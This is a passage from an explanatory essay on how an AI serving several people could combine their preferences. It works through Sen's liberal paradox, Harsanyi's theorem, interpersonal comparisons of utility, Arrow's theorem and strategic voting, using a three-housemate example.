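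Even with this change, the rule can choose an evening that nobody prefers. Before Ana's next exam, she again gives the quiet evening 7 and the party 1. Thinking only of themselves, Ben gives the quiet evening 1 and the party 5, and Chloe gives them 1 and 4. But Ben and Chloe each add 5 points to the quiet evening for Ana's sake, so all three prefer it. If the AI leaves out those added points, the party wins by 10 to 9.

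This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. An AI that serves these three people seems to have no reason ever to violate the principle. However, the principle can conflict with personal freedom.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule can always follow the Pareto principle and also let people make even a few decisions about their own lives. His example has three possible outcomes: a prude reads a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a less inhibited man reads it, or nobody does.

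| Rank | The prude | The other man |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Second | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| Third | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would like to read it, but he would like the prude's discomfort even more. Suppose each has the final say on his own reading:

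1. The only difference between nobody reading and the prude reading is what the prude does, so he decides. He prefers not to read, so nobody reading beats the prude reading.
2. The only difference between the other man reading and nobody reading is what the other man does, so he decides. He prefers to read, so the other man reading beats nobody reading.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading to the other man reading. By the Pareto principle, the prude reading beats the other man reading.

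The prude reading therefore ranks above the other man reading, which ranks above nobody reading, which ranks above the prude reading, so an AI that chooses for them has no best option. If it chooses that nobody reads, it overrules the other man about his own reading. If it chooses that the prude reads, it overrules the prude about his. If it chooses that the other man reads, it rejects an outcome both men prefer, which is that the prude reads.

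The same thing can happen when the two people's decisions concern different matters. Suppose one person has the final say between *x* and *y*, and the other between *z* and *w*. The first ranks the options, from best to worst, *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, so *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, *z* beats *w*, and *w* beats *x*.

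Some philosophers hoped to weaken the result by allowing that people may understand the same events differently. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, Hun Chung has proved that rights and the Pareto principle can still conflict in that case.

### Ways out of the cycle

Sen would sometimes give up the Pareto principle. The two men agree that the prude should read the book, but only because each cares more about interfering with the other than about his own reading. Sen thinks a unanimous preference of this kind need not be decisive, so the other man may read the book instead. Robert Nozick would put rights first in every case, so that society chooses only among the options left after people have exercised them. The drawback is that both men get an outcome they like less than the prude reading the book, and nobody else benefits.

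Allan Gibbard would let people trade their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the other man promised not to. If both agreed, neither would lose a right against his will. Chang defends this solution because a liberal who forbids the bargain is telling two adults which of their wishes should matter most to them.

One of Sen's replies is that the bargain is hard to enforce, since the other man cannot make sure that the prude reads the book. Chang answers that this is a practical problem and doesn't show that the trade would be bad if it worked. Sen also complains that under Gibbard's system personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle. Chang answers that a person's right gives way only when he himself cares more about something else.

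Sen's best reply is that one of them might refuse to trade because he believes in minding his own business, even though the trade would make both of them happier. But then they don't both prefer the trade, all things considered. Sen can still define the Pareto principle by happiness, so that the refusal violates it, but a principle that requires making someone happier against his wishes is much less appealing.

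One can also exclude meddlesome preferences before applying the Pareto principle. Craven (1982) describes a version by Kotaro Suzumura in which one "liberal individual" is enough to break the cycle. This person presses only preferences that are compatible with other people's choices about their own lives. If the prude is liberal in this sense, he does not press his preference for nobody reading the book over the other man reading it. Because he also prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, he then cannot consistently press his preference for reading it himself over the other man reading it. This removes the unanimous preference, and the other man reads the book.

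The prude restrains himself under Suzumura's proposal, whereas under Dworkin's rule the AI would exclude his preference whether or not he agreed. This difference matters most when the preferences are kind. Ben and Chloe would have good reason to object if an AI discarded their concern for Ana and then gave all three a party.

Gibbard's solution seems the best of these for an AI, provided the people involved have actually agreed to the trade. An AI that only predicts their agreement might have misunderstood one of them, who would then lose a right he never gave up.

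### Kaplow and Shavell's objection to fairness

Kaplow and Shavell claim, more broadly, that any measure of social welfare that depends on something besides people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. If they are right, this is a problem for Dworkin's rule and every other principle of fairness.

Their argument is roughly this. Suppose two evenings would each give Ana, Ben and Chloe 5 points, but the AI ranks one lower because some of its points come from meddling. Now add a chocolate for each person to the lower-ranked evening. If a tiny improvement can raise an evening only slightly in the ranking, a small enough chocolate will leave it below the other. But all three now prefer the evening with the chocolates, so the AI's ranking violates the Pareto principle.

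Chang rejects the assumption that tiny improvements have only tiny effects on the ranking. He proposes a procedure that puts unanimous preferences first. The AI starts with the fairest option, counting only personal preferences. If everyone prefers another option to that one, the AI chooses the fairest of the options they all prefer. The evening with the chocolates therefore ranks above the fair one as soon as everyone prefers it, however small the chocolates are.

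In Sen's example, Chang's procedure starts with the other man reading the book and moves to the prude reading it, because both men prefer that. Chang then supposes that the other man bears the prude ill will, and that society must also divide some money between the two, who would benefit from it equally. An AI that counted every preference would give the prude less than half the money, and strong enough malice would leave him worse off than at the fair starting point. Chang's procedure has the prude read the book but divides the money equally.

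Kaplow and Shavell find such jumps odd. Suppose one policy leaves everyone better off, though one person gains only a penny, and another is identical except that this person loses a penny. They ask why fairness should matter in the second case but not the first. Chang replies that only the second requires someone to make a sacrifice to satisfy other people's preferences.

That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but an AI's estimates will rarely be accurate to a penny. When the AI is unsure whether someone gains or loses, it should ask that person. Another drawback of Chang's procedure is that its ranking of two options can depend on which others are available, which violates a condition of Arrow's theorem on voting.

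The conflict Kaplow and Shavell describe will be rare in large groups, because a single person who prefers the fair outcome can prevent unanimity. An AI that serves millions of people will mostly have to decide when some may lose so that others can gain.

### A content filter that many people share

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls external preferences "nosy" and says they are everywhere in content moderation. Suppose a library app has 1,000 members and one AI filter for all of them. A sexually explicit novel is worth 5 points to each of the 100 members who want to read it. The other 900 would each lose 1 point from knowing that others were reading it. An AI that adds everything up gets 500 − 900 = −400 and blocks the book. If it leaves out the disapproval, the total is 500 and the book stays.

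Some of the 900 may only want to avoid seeing the novel when they open the app. That is a personal preference, and the app can satisfy it by giving each member a separate filter. The members who are still dissatisfied want to control what other people read.

But the AI cannot dismiss every objection to what other people read. Stanford's examples of nosy preferences include not wanting others to see bomb-making instructions, and wanting to stop the disclosure of other people's personal data. In both cases somebody's own interests are at stake, because a bomb could kill her or a stranger could misuse her medical records. The filter can protect those interests even if it ignores everyone else's disapproval.

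Objectors can try to turn any external preference into a personal one by saying that the book distresses them. A useful test is whether the harm would still occur if they never found out who had read it. Their distress over the novel would disappear, but the bomb would be just as dangerous. People may still reasonably disagree about whether a violent video makes its viewers more dangerous, but the test at least directs the argument towards evidence about what the video does.

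The AI also needs to know what a complaint means. If the app has only a "report" button, the same click can mean "I don't want to see this" or "nobody should see this". Dworkin noticed a similar problem with voting, since you can't tell from a vote whether people are voting about their own lives or other people's. He therefore defends rights to free expression and to personal and sexual choices as protection against majorities that probably depend on external preferences. Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, objects that Dworkin stays too close to utilitarianism to take rights as seriously as he should. Indeed, if rights only compensate for unclear votes, an AI that could separate people's motives perfectly would seem not to need them. Real filters are far less accurate than that, so designers have reason to protect members' choice of reading from the start and to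 offer separate buttons for the two complaints.

Members could still trade, as Gibbard proposes. If the prude and the other man belonged to the app, it could offer them their bargain and check that the prude had opened every page. But it should not block the other man's copy until he agrees. If disapproval alone could block a book, members could gain influence by exaggerating how offended they were. When the reader's right comes first, an objector has to offer him something he wants in return.

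Some disputes about the app remain even after disapproval is left out. If the app can afford only one new book, its members may want different ones. When 100 members would gain 5 points each from a novel and 300 would gain 2 each from a cookbook, the cookbook wins by 600 points to 500. This assumes that a point means the same for every member.

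## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

Chloe's choices don't show how big her points are compared with Ana's or Ben's. After the AI's corrections, Ana gives the quiet evening 7, poker 4 and the party 1. Ben gives them 4, 2 and 5, and Chloe gives them 3, 3 and 4. The quiet evening wins with 14 points to the party's 10. If Chloe had written 30, 30 and 40, she would accept the same gambles, but the party would win by 46 to 41. An AI that adds up scores therefore needs a reason to add them and a way to put them on one scale.

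### Choosing as if one could be anyone

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi imagines a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him a millionaire. This is only a personal preference. Harsanyi thinks it would be a moral judgement if the man chose as though he had the same chance of ending up in any position in either society. He may know he is rich, but he has to try to disregard it.

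A rational person who chose this way would maximise expected utility. With *n* people, each position has probability 1/*n*, so a society's expected utility is

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*

This is the average of everyone's utilities. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three housemates, and of having that housemate's tastes, can expect a utility of about 4.7 from the quiet evening, 3.3 from the party and 3 from poker.

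The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, but concluded that people would choose to make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought this was an irrational way to deal with risk. Neither version of the thought experiment can provide the common scale, because the person choosing must already be able to compare a quiet evening as Ana with a party as Chloe.

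### Harsanyi's 1955 theorem

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. It concerns lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, from better to worse for the group, satisfies them too.
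3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking that does not jump when probabilities change slightly. They also require independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which of the two is better. The last of Harsanyi's conditions is a strong form of the Pareto principle. Together, the three conditions imply that the overall score of a lottery is a weighted sum of people's utilities,

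*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

where every weight *a* is positive. One can also add a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. List each person's expected utility for a lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto principle they have the same overall score. The score therefore depends only on the list.
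2. Toss a coin between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries. The overall score must also be halfway, because it too is an expected utility. The same holds for any other probabilities.
3. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, always behaves like this.
4. If a change benefits one person and affects nobody else, the score must rise, so that person's weight is positive.

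Multiplying utilities, for example, breaks these conditions. It gives the quiet evening 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 and the party 1 × 5 × 4 = 20, so a coin toss between them should score their average, 52. The toss gives Ana, Ben and Chloe expected utilities of 4, 4.5 and 3.5. If some other evening gave them those utilities for certain, all three would be indifferent between it and the toss, but multiplying their utilities would score it 63, not 52.

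The economist Peter Diamond doubted that the overall ranking should satisfy the axioms. Suppose Ana and Chloe want the last place on the pottery course equally, and giving it to either of them would be equally good overall. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving the place to Ana, but the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better. A defender of the axioms can answer that being treated fairly is part of the outcome, so the AI should include it in people's utilities. This reply is reasonable, but it makes those utilities harder to measure.

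Someone who accepts all the conditions still has to find the weights. In the household, the theorem rules out poker, because Ana and Ben prefer the quiet evening to it and Chloe is indifferent. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have weights *a*, *b* and *c*, the quiet evening beats the party only when 6*a* is greater than *b* + *c*. Harsanyi adds an axiom of equal treatment, which makes the weights equal. With equal weights, the quiet evening wins if Chloe writes 3, 3 and 4, but the party wins if she writes 30, 30 and 40, so the axiom helps only once the scores are on a common scale.

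### Sen's and Weymark's objection

Sen thought Harsanyi had proved less than he claimed. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes him as writing that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but the numbers Harsanyi adds up describe choices among gambles. Poker would score 6.4 for Ana instead of 4 if she would give it up only for a 90 percent chance of the quiet evening. That choice could mean that she likes poker nearly as much as the quiet evening, or that she likes it much less but hates uncertainty.

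Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to risk show how much things matter to them. He describes a man who pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000. At those odds, the ticket makes sense only if winning matters at least 1,000 times as much to him as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the stake. Perhaps he needs $1,000 for the deposit on a car. Harsanyi's reply works if the man buys the ticket to get the car, but it doesn't work for someone who enjoys or dreads the gamble itself. The method suits Ben especially badly, because the AI would be measuring his utility by how he gambles, and he finds gambling hard to resist.

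The economist John Weymark put the objection in mathematical form in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991). Squaring Ana's 7, 4 and 1 gives 49, 16 and 1, which rank the evenings in the same order. If the squares are the true measure of wellbeing, Harsanyi's sum adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing, so a gain counts for less when it goes to someone already well off. This would be a form of prioritarianism, which gives priority to the worse off, and utilitarians reject it.

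Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by imagining a traditional utilitarian who measures wellbeing in some independent way and ranks risk-free outcomes by total wellbeing. They assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. His theorem then implies that the ranking must also follow a weighted sum of people's gamble-based utilities. If people's circumstances vary enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's wellbeing score is their gamble-based utility with a different zero and unit, so the score can't be, for example, the square or square root of that utility.

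Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory the word "wellbeing" probably had no precise meaning that settled whether one gain was twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark had considered another defence, by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that it rightly drew on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it was good enough as an ethical argument.

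An AI's designers could reasonably adopt gambles as a convention for measuring how strongly one person prefers something, at least for people unlike Ben. They would still need another way to set the weights on different people's preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that their weights may be unequal, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

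### Comparing people by empathy

Harsanyi points out that people compare each other's gains all the time. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody has to decide who needs it most, and it would be silly to let everyone go hungry because of philosophical doubts about such comparisons. People make them by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education and background. For example, someone who hates seafood should judge a fish lover's dinner by the fish lover's tastes rather than her own.

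Harsanyi assumes that people's basic reactions are much the same once we allow for such differences. He calls this the similarity postulate. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe another person's feelings. But he argues that people already rely on it when they believe that others have feelings at all, so they can't consistently hold that belief and reject every comparison between people.

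This is a good argument for making rough comparisons, and they may be all the AI needs. If Ben's and Chloe's points are worth the same, the quiet evening beats the party as long as one of Ana's points is worth more than a third of one of theirs. The AI can be fairly confident of this because Ana has an exam and the other two don't. But the similarity postulate is about human beings. An AI that reacts differently from them cannot simply imagine itself in Ana's place, so it would have to learn from the comparisons people make, some of which are mistaken.

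Harsanyi makes these comparisons more formal with extended preferences, which rank pairs of a person and an outcome. For example, someone might prefer being Ana on a quiet evening to being Chloe at a party. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two flaws in Harsanyi's version. Some people have attributes that the judge could not acquire without becoming someone else. The judge may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to wellbeing, as when she would rather be an honest pauper than a comfortable thief.

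Adler would instead ask what the judge wants for Ana and Chloe out of concern for each of them. He expects judges to disagree, so he would use many of them and accept that some comparisons have no answer. This avoids the problem of becoming somebody else, but the AI would need another method when the judges disagree.

People with different values are likely to disagree about who is better off. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes Paul, who would rather be a struggling artist who loves art than a rich banker who loves banking. Rob would rather be the banker. If each has the life he prefers, each thinks he is better off than the other, and an AI that compares their welfare has to choose whose view to use.

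Paul's preferences might also change. On a scale from 0 to 1, he now gives the banker's life 0.3, but he might give it 1 after becoming a banker. Voorhoeve thinks that relying on either score has serious drawbacks, because using the later score ignores Paul's present wish to stay an artist, while using the present one means judging his later life by values he no longer holds. He suggests using a list of goods that people with different outlooks all recognise as valuable. That would make comparisons easier, but wellbeing would no longer depend only on a person's own preferences.

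### Giving everyone the same range

Another option is to give each person's scores the same range, which avoids comparing feelings. The AI subtracts each housemate's lowest score from each of their scores, then divides by the gap between their highest and lowest. Everyone's favourite evening then scores 1 and their least favourite 0.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
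| Poker for money | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Party | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Now the party wins. The gap between Ana's best and worst evenings has shrunk from 6 points to 1, while Chloe's 1-point gap is unchanged. In effect, the AI has weighted Ana's preferences by 1/6, Ben's by 1/3 and Chloe's by 1.

The AI could instead give everyone's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean. This takes all the options into account rather than just the best and worst. The party still wins, by about 1.26 to 0.78.

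Rescaling can be a sensible default when the AI has no evidence about how much is at stake for each person. It gives people similar influence, and Chloe can't gain influence by multiplying all her scores by ten. But the household AI does have such evidence. Rescaling ignores Ana's exam and treats Chloe's slight preference for the party as if it mattered as much to Chloe as the exam does to Ana.

The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the AI adds an evening of cleaning, which Ana scores at 1, Ben at 2 and Chloe at 0. Ana's and Ben's ranges stay the same, but Chloe's now runs from 0 to 4, so her rescaled score for the quiet evening rises from 0 to 0.75. The quiet evening then wins by about 2.42 to 2. Whoever writes the list of options could therefore influence the choice by adding one that a particular housemate hates.

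Voorhoeve describes a scale that avoids this by running from the worst life a person could have to the best. If Paul is indifferent between being a struggling artist and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of his best life and a 20 percent chance of his worst, being a struggling artist scores 0.8. Adding an evening of cleaning to the list would not change this scale. Using it still requires assuming that the gap between the best and worst lives is equally large for everyone, and the AI would have to measure the value of a single evening as a tiny fraction of that gap.

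### Nozick's utility monster

If the AI does not rescale people's utilities, one person whose utilities are very large can get everything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains far more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose. An AI that maximised total utility would keep sacrificing everyone else to it. Russell lists utility monsters among the problems for a robot that serves many people.

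Even a mild utility monster could get her way. The party goes ahead tonight if it is worth more than 8 points to Chloe. If it is worth 1,000, she can have a party every night, whatever exams Ana has.

The AI would also find it hard to tell whether Chloe really gains that much or just uses bigger numbers, because she would accept the same gambles either way. If Chloe's reactions are like other people's, as the similarity postulate assumes, her score of 1,000 probably reflects a different unit rather than a larger gain. This reasoning would not apply to a mind very different from a human one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some future AI systems could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.

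Giving everyone the same range would limit the monster's influence, but it would also limit the claims of people in great need. Someone in severe pain may gain far more from a painkiller than her healthy neighbour gains from a film, and most people would think the painkiller should come first for that reason. An AI that gives both people the same range might treat the two gains as equal.

### When people disagree about the facts

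Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on the probability of each outcome. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that when people disagree about these probabilities, the weights on their preferences should change over time if the AI's policy, or plan, is to be efficient. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

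In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They don't care about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, compared with 20 from an even split.

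*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that no fixed weights would lead the robot to do this. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving her the cake is worth 30*r*, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − *r*). None of these values depends on the colour, so the robot splits the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the same person whatever the colour. If *r* is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could let the colour decide between them, but one person would still expect 20 points at most.

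*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) had already derived the solution, which is to multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the cake is now worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, compared with 10 for an even split and 1.5 for giving it to Bob. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. If they had held the same beliefs, their weights would have stayed in the same proportion, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

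Desai and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with two goals. One owner wanted the robot to reach Goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach Goal 2 and believed one move in five failed. In a world where moves always worked, the robot first headed for Goal 2, but turned towards Goal 1 after eight successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the robot's first move failed, and from then on it gave no weight to the owner who believed moves always worked. Desai and colleagues note that an owner who is losing may be tempted to stop cooperating.

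The shifting weights are efficient only when judged by people's own beliefs. In the cake example, one person always gets everything, so the total is always 30 points, while an even split would total 40. They prefer the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. This objection is strong for an AI that serves the public, because people with less access to information would tend to make worse predictions and lose influence even over matters unrelated to their mistakes.

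The AI could often tell people what it knows before they agree on a policy. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If better evidence would lead them to agree, the AI should share it rather than let them bet the cake on a mistaken belief.

### Who gets any weight

Before choosing weights, the designers have to decide whose preferences to count. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, calls this the question of standing. He separates it from the questions of how to measure people's views and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers have to settle all three in advance and cannot leave them to the AI. For example, if the AI asked people who should count, it would already need to know whom to ask.

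The household AI has so far counted only Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose five friends would come to the party, and each would gain 1 point from it. Counting them raises the party from 10 points to 15, so it beats the quiet evening. If the AI also counts a neighbour who gives a quiet evening 3 points and a noisy one 0, the quiet evening wins by 17 to 15. Both times, the result changes because the AI counts more people, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

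Counting the preferences of everyone in the world would avoid arbitrary limits, but it would make a household robot much less attractive to buy. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot that leaves its tired owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. He calls this the Somalia problem. Designers could let the robot give its owners priority while forbidding it to harm outsiders, but this limits whom the robot has to help, so it would no longer simply maximise everyone's preference satisfaction.

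Future people cannot tell an AI what they want, and its choices may affect how many of them there are. Adding up utilities and averaging them give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed, but the rankings can differ when it changes. The quiet evening gives the three housemates a total of 14 and an average of about 4.7. A fourth person with a score of 4 would raise the total to 18 but lower the average to 4.5. Harsanyi preferred the average, which would count against creating someone whose life was good but slightly below average.

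Animals also have interests that they cannot put into words. If only humans have standing, an animal is protected only because people care about it. An AI that followed Dworkin's rule would not count that concern, because it is an external preference, so the animal would have no protection unless it had standing of its own.

Baum also asks whether to count the AI itself. Excluding it would be a serious mistake if it could suffer. But if each copy of an AI counted separately, a company could outweigh the household just by running more copies of a program that liked parties.

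## Choosing the rule that combines preferences

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe accept the common scale and agree that only the three of them count. The AI still has to decide how to combine their preferences. It could add up their scores, hold a vote, or pick the evening on which the worst-off person does best. On the corrected scores, the last two rules lead to different evenings.

### Five rules applied to the same scores

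Besides adding up the scores, there are four well-known rules:

- Worst-off first, which Rawls made famous, looks at the lowest score each evening gives anyone and picks the evening where that score is highest.
- The product of gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. It multiplies together what each person gains over a fallback, meaning what happens if they fail to agree. Here the fallback is worth 0 to everyone.
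- Pairwise majority compares the evenings two at a time and picks one that beats each of the others.
- The Borda count gives an evening 2 points for each person who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second and 0 for each who ranks it last. Tied evenings share their points.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest score | Product | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 84 | 3.5 |
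| Poker for money | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Party | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 4 |

The sum, worst-off-first and product rules all select the quiet evening. The Borda count selects the party by half a point. Pairwise majority also selects the party, because Ben and Chloe both prefer it to each of the other evenings.

Three of the rules agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose an evening of television would give each housemate 3.1 points. Television then ranks above the quiet evening under worst-off first, even though Ana loses 3.9 points and Ben loses 0.9 while Chloe gains only 0.1. The quiet evening still ranks higher under the sum and the product.

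The product depends on the proportion by which each person's gain changes. Moving from the party to the quiet evening multiplies Ana's gain by 7 and cuts Ben's to four-fifths and Chloe's to three-quarters, so the product rises by a factor of 7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 4.2. If Chloe multiplied all her scores by ten, every product would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same. The products also depend heavily on the fallback. If each person's fallback were their own least favourite evening, every evening would leave somebody with a gain of 0, so all three products would be 0.

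*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that which rules an AI can use depends on which comparisons between people are possible. Adding people's utilities requires a common scale, giving priority to the worst-off requires the AI to know who is worse off, and multiplying utilities requires only a fallback outcome for each person. Pairwise majority and the Borda count require no comparisons between people, which is their main attraction for anyone who doubts that a common scale exists.

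### What a ranking leaves out

The voting rules select the party because two people prefer it, and they do not account for Ana losing 6 points while Ben and Chloe gain only 1 each. If Ana instead gave the quiet evening 7, poker 6.8 and the party 6.5, her ranking would be the same, but the party would have the highest total, 15.5. An AI that collects only rankings cannot tell these two households apart, so it has to choose the same evening in both.

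This matters less when the people in the minority are no more likely than anyone else to care a lot. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reports a result by Robert Weber for the case where everyone's utilities are independent and spread evenly over the same range. With enough voters, the Borda count then does about as well as any rule at maximising the total. Those assumptions may be a fair approximation when thousands of people choose a colour scheme, but they are a poor one when the person in the minority has an exam or when a city votes on removing a wheelchair ramp.

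### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. The household's original scores came close to this. Ana ranked the evenings quiet, poker, party, and Ben ranked them poker, party, quiet. Chloe put the party first and was indifferent between the others. If she had slightly preferred the quiet evening to poker, the votes would have gone like this:

1. Ana and Chloe prefer the quiet evening to poker.
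2. Ana and Ben prefer poker to the party.
3. Ben and Chloe prefer the party to the quiet evening.

Whichever evening the AI picked, two of the three people would want to replace it with another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. He considered procedures that turn people's rankings into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a procedure might be expected to meet:

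1. Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties and never with a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

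Arrow's theorem says that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

The cycle helps to explain why. Under independence, the AI must settle each pair of evenings separately, and the household splits two to one on each pair. Always siding with the majority produces a cycle, so the AI must sometimes depart from the majority. Arrow proved that it can do this and meet the other conditions only by following the same person on every pair.

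Every rule violates at least one desirable condition. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, since it sometimes produces a cycle. Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing this condition slightly, so that strict preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, leads to a group whose members each hold a veto. This is little improvement if one member always objects.

The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the household can also watch a film, which Ben ranks third and Chloe ranks last. With four options, a first place earns 3 points. If Ana ranks the film last, the party beats the quiet evening by 7 points to 6.5. If she ranks it second, the quiet evening wins by 6.5 to 6. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about the quiet evening or the party, and the film loses either way. Stanford's textbook chapter points out that the Borda count still meets a weaker condition,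 which lets the result between two options depend on how many others each person places between them. One can defend this as a rough measure of how strongly people feel, but the measure depends on which other options are on the list.

Other rules give up the unrestricted domain. If the housemates are setting the thermostat, each probably has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which has as many voters' favourites above it as below. Still other rules give up the Pareto condition by sometimes letting people's rights override a unanimous preference, as Sen suggested for the prude and his book.

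The sum, worst-off-first and product rules avoid Arrow's theorem by using scores as well as rankings. The totals for the quiet evening and the party depend only on people's scores for those two evenings, so adding a film to the list doesn't change which total is higher unless somebody rescales the scores. Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. But anyone who accepts rough comparisons between people can reasonably see his theorem as a reason to use them, because rankings alone contain too little information.

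### When people misreport their preferences

Scores give people more to lie about. If Chloe reports 9 instead of 4 for the party, its total rises from 10 to 15 and beats the quiet evening's 14. She gets an evening worth 4 to her instead of 3, while the household's true total falls from 14 to 10.

The others may do the same. Suppose everyone gives 10 to the option they prefer, either the quiet evening or the party, and 0 to the other. The party then wins by 20 to 10, as it would in a simple vote. An AI that adds up exaggerated scores can therefore lose the information about how strongly people feel, which is what made adding scores attractive.

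Worst-off first and the product have a different weakness. They reward people for claiming to be miserable. If Chloe scores both the quiet evening and poker at 0, the party has the highest minimum, 1, and the only product above 0. Under the product rule, she could not get the party chosen just by exaggerating how much she likes it, because even a 10 would raise its product only to 50, compared with 84 for the quiet evening.

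People can also manipulate the Borda count. If Ana really ranks the film last, she can get her quiet evening by claiming it is her second choice. Nisarg Shah's lecture slides give a similar example, in which a voter moves his favourite's main rival from second place to last. The slides also quote Borda's reply to such criticism, that he intended his scheme "only for honest men".

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a rule always picks exactly one winner without using chance, accepts any ranking, and gives at least three options some way of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite. The theorem also covers rules that use scores, since people who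 can lie about their rankings can lie about their scores too.

Each condition of the theorem suggests an exception. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the theorem covers only rules that always produce a single winner, while most ordinary voting rules sometimes produce ties. This is little help to an AI that must choose a single evening, because it needs a way to break ties.

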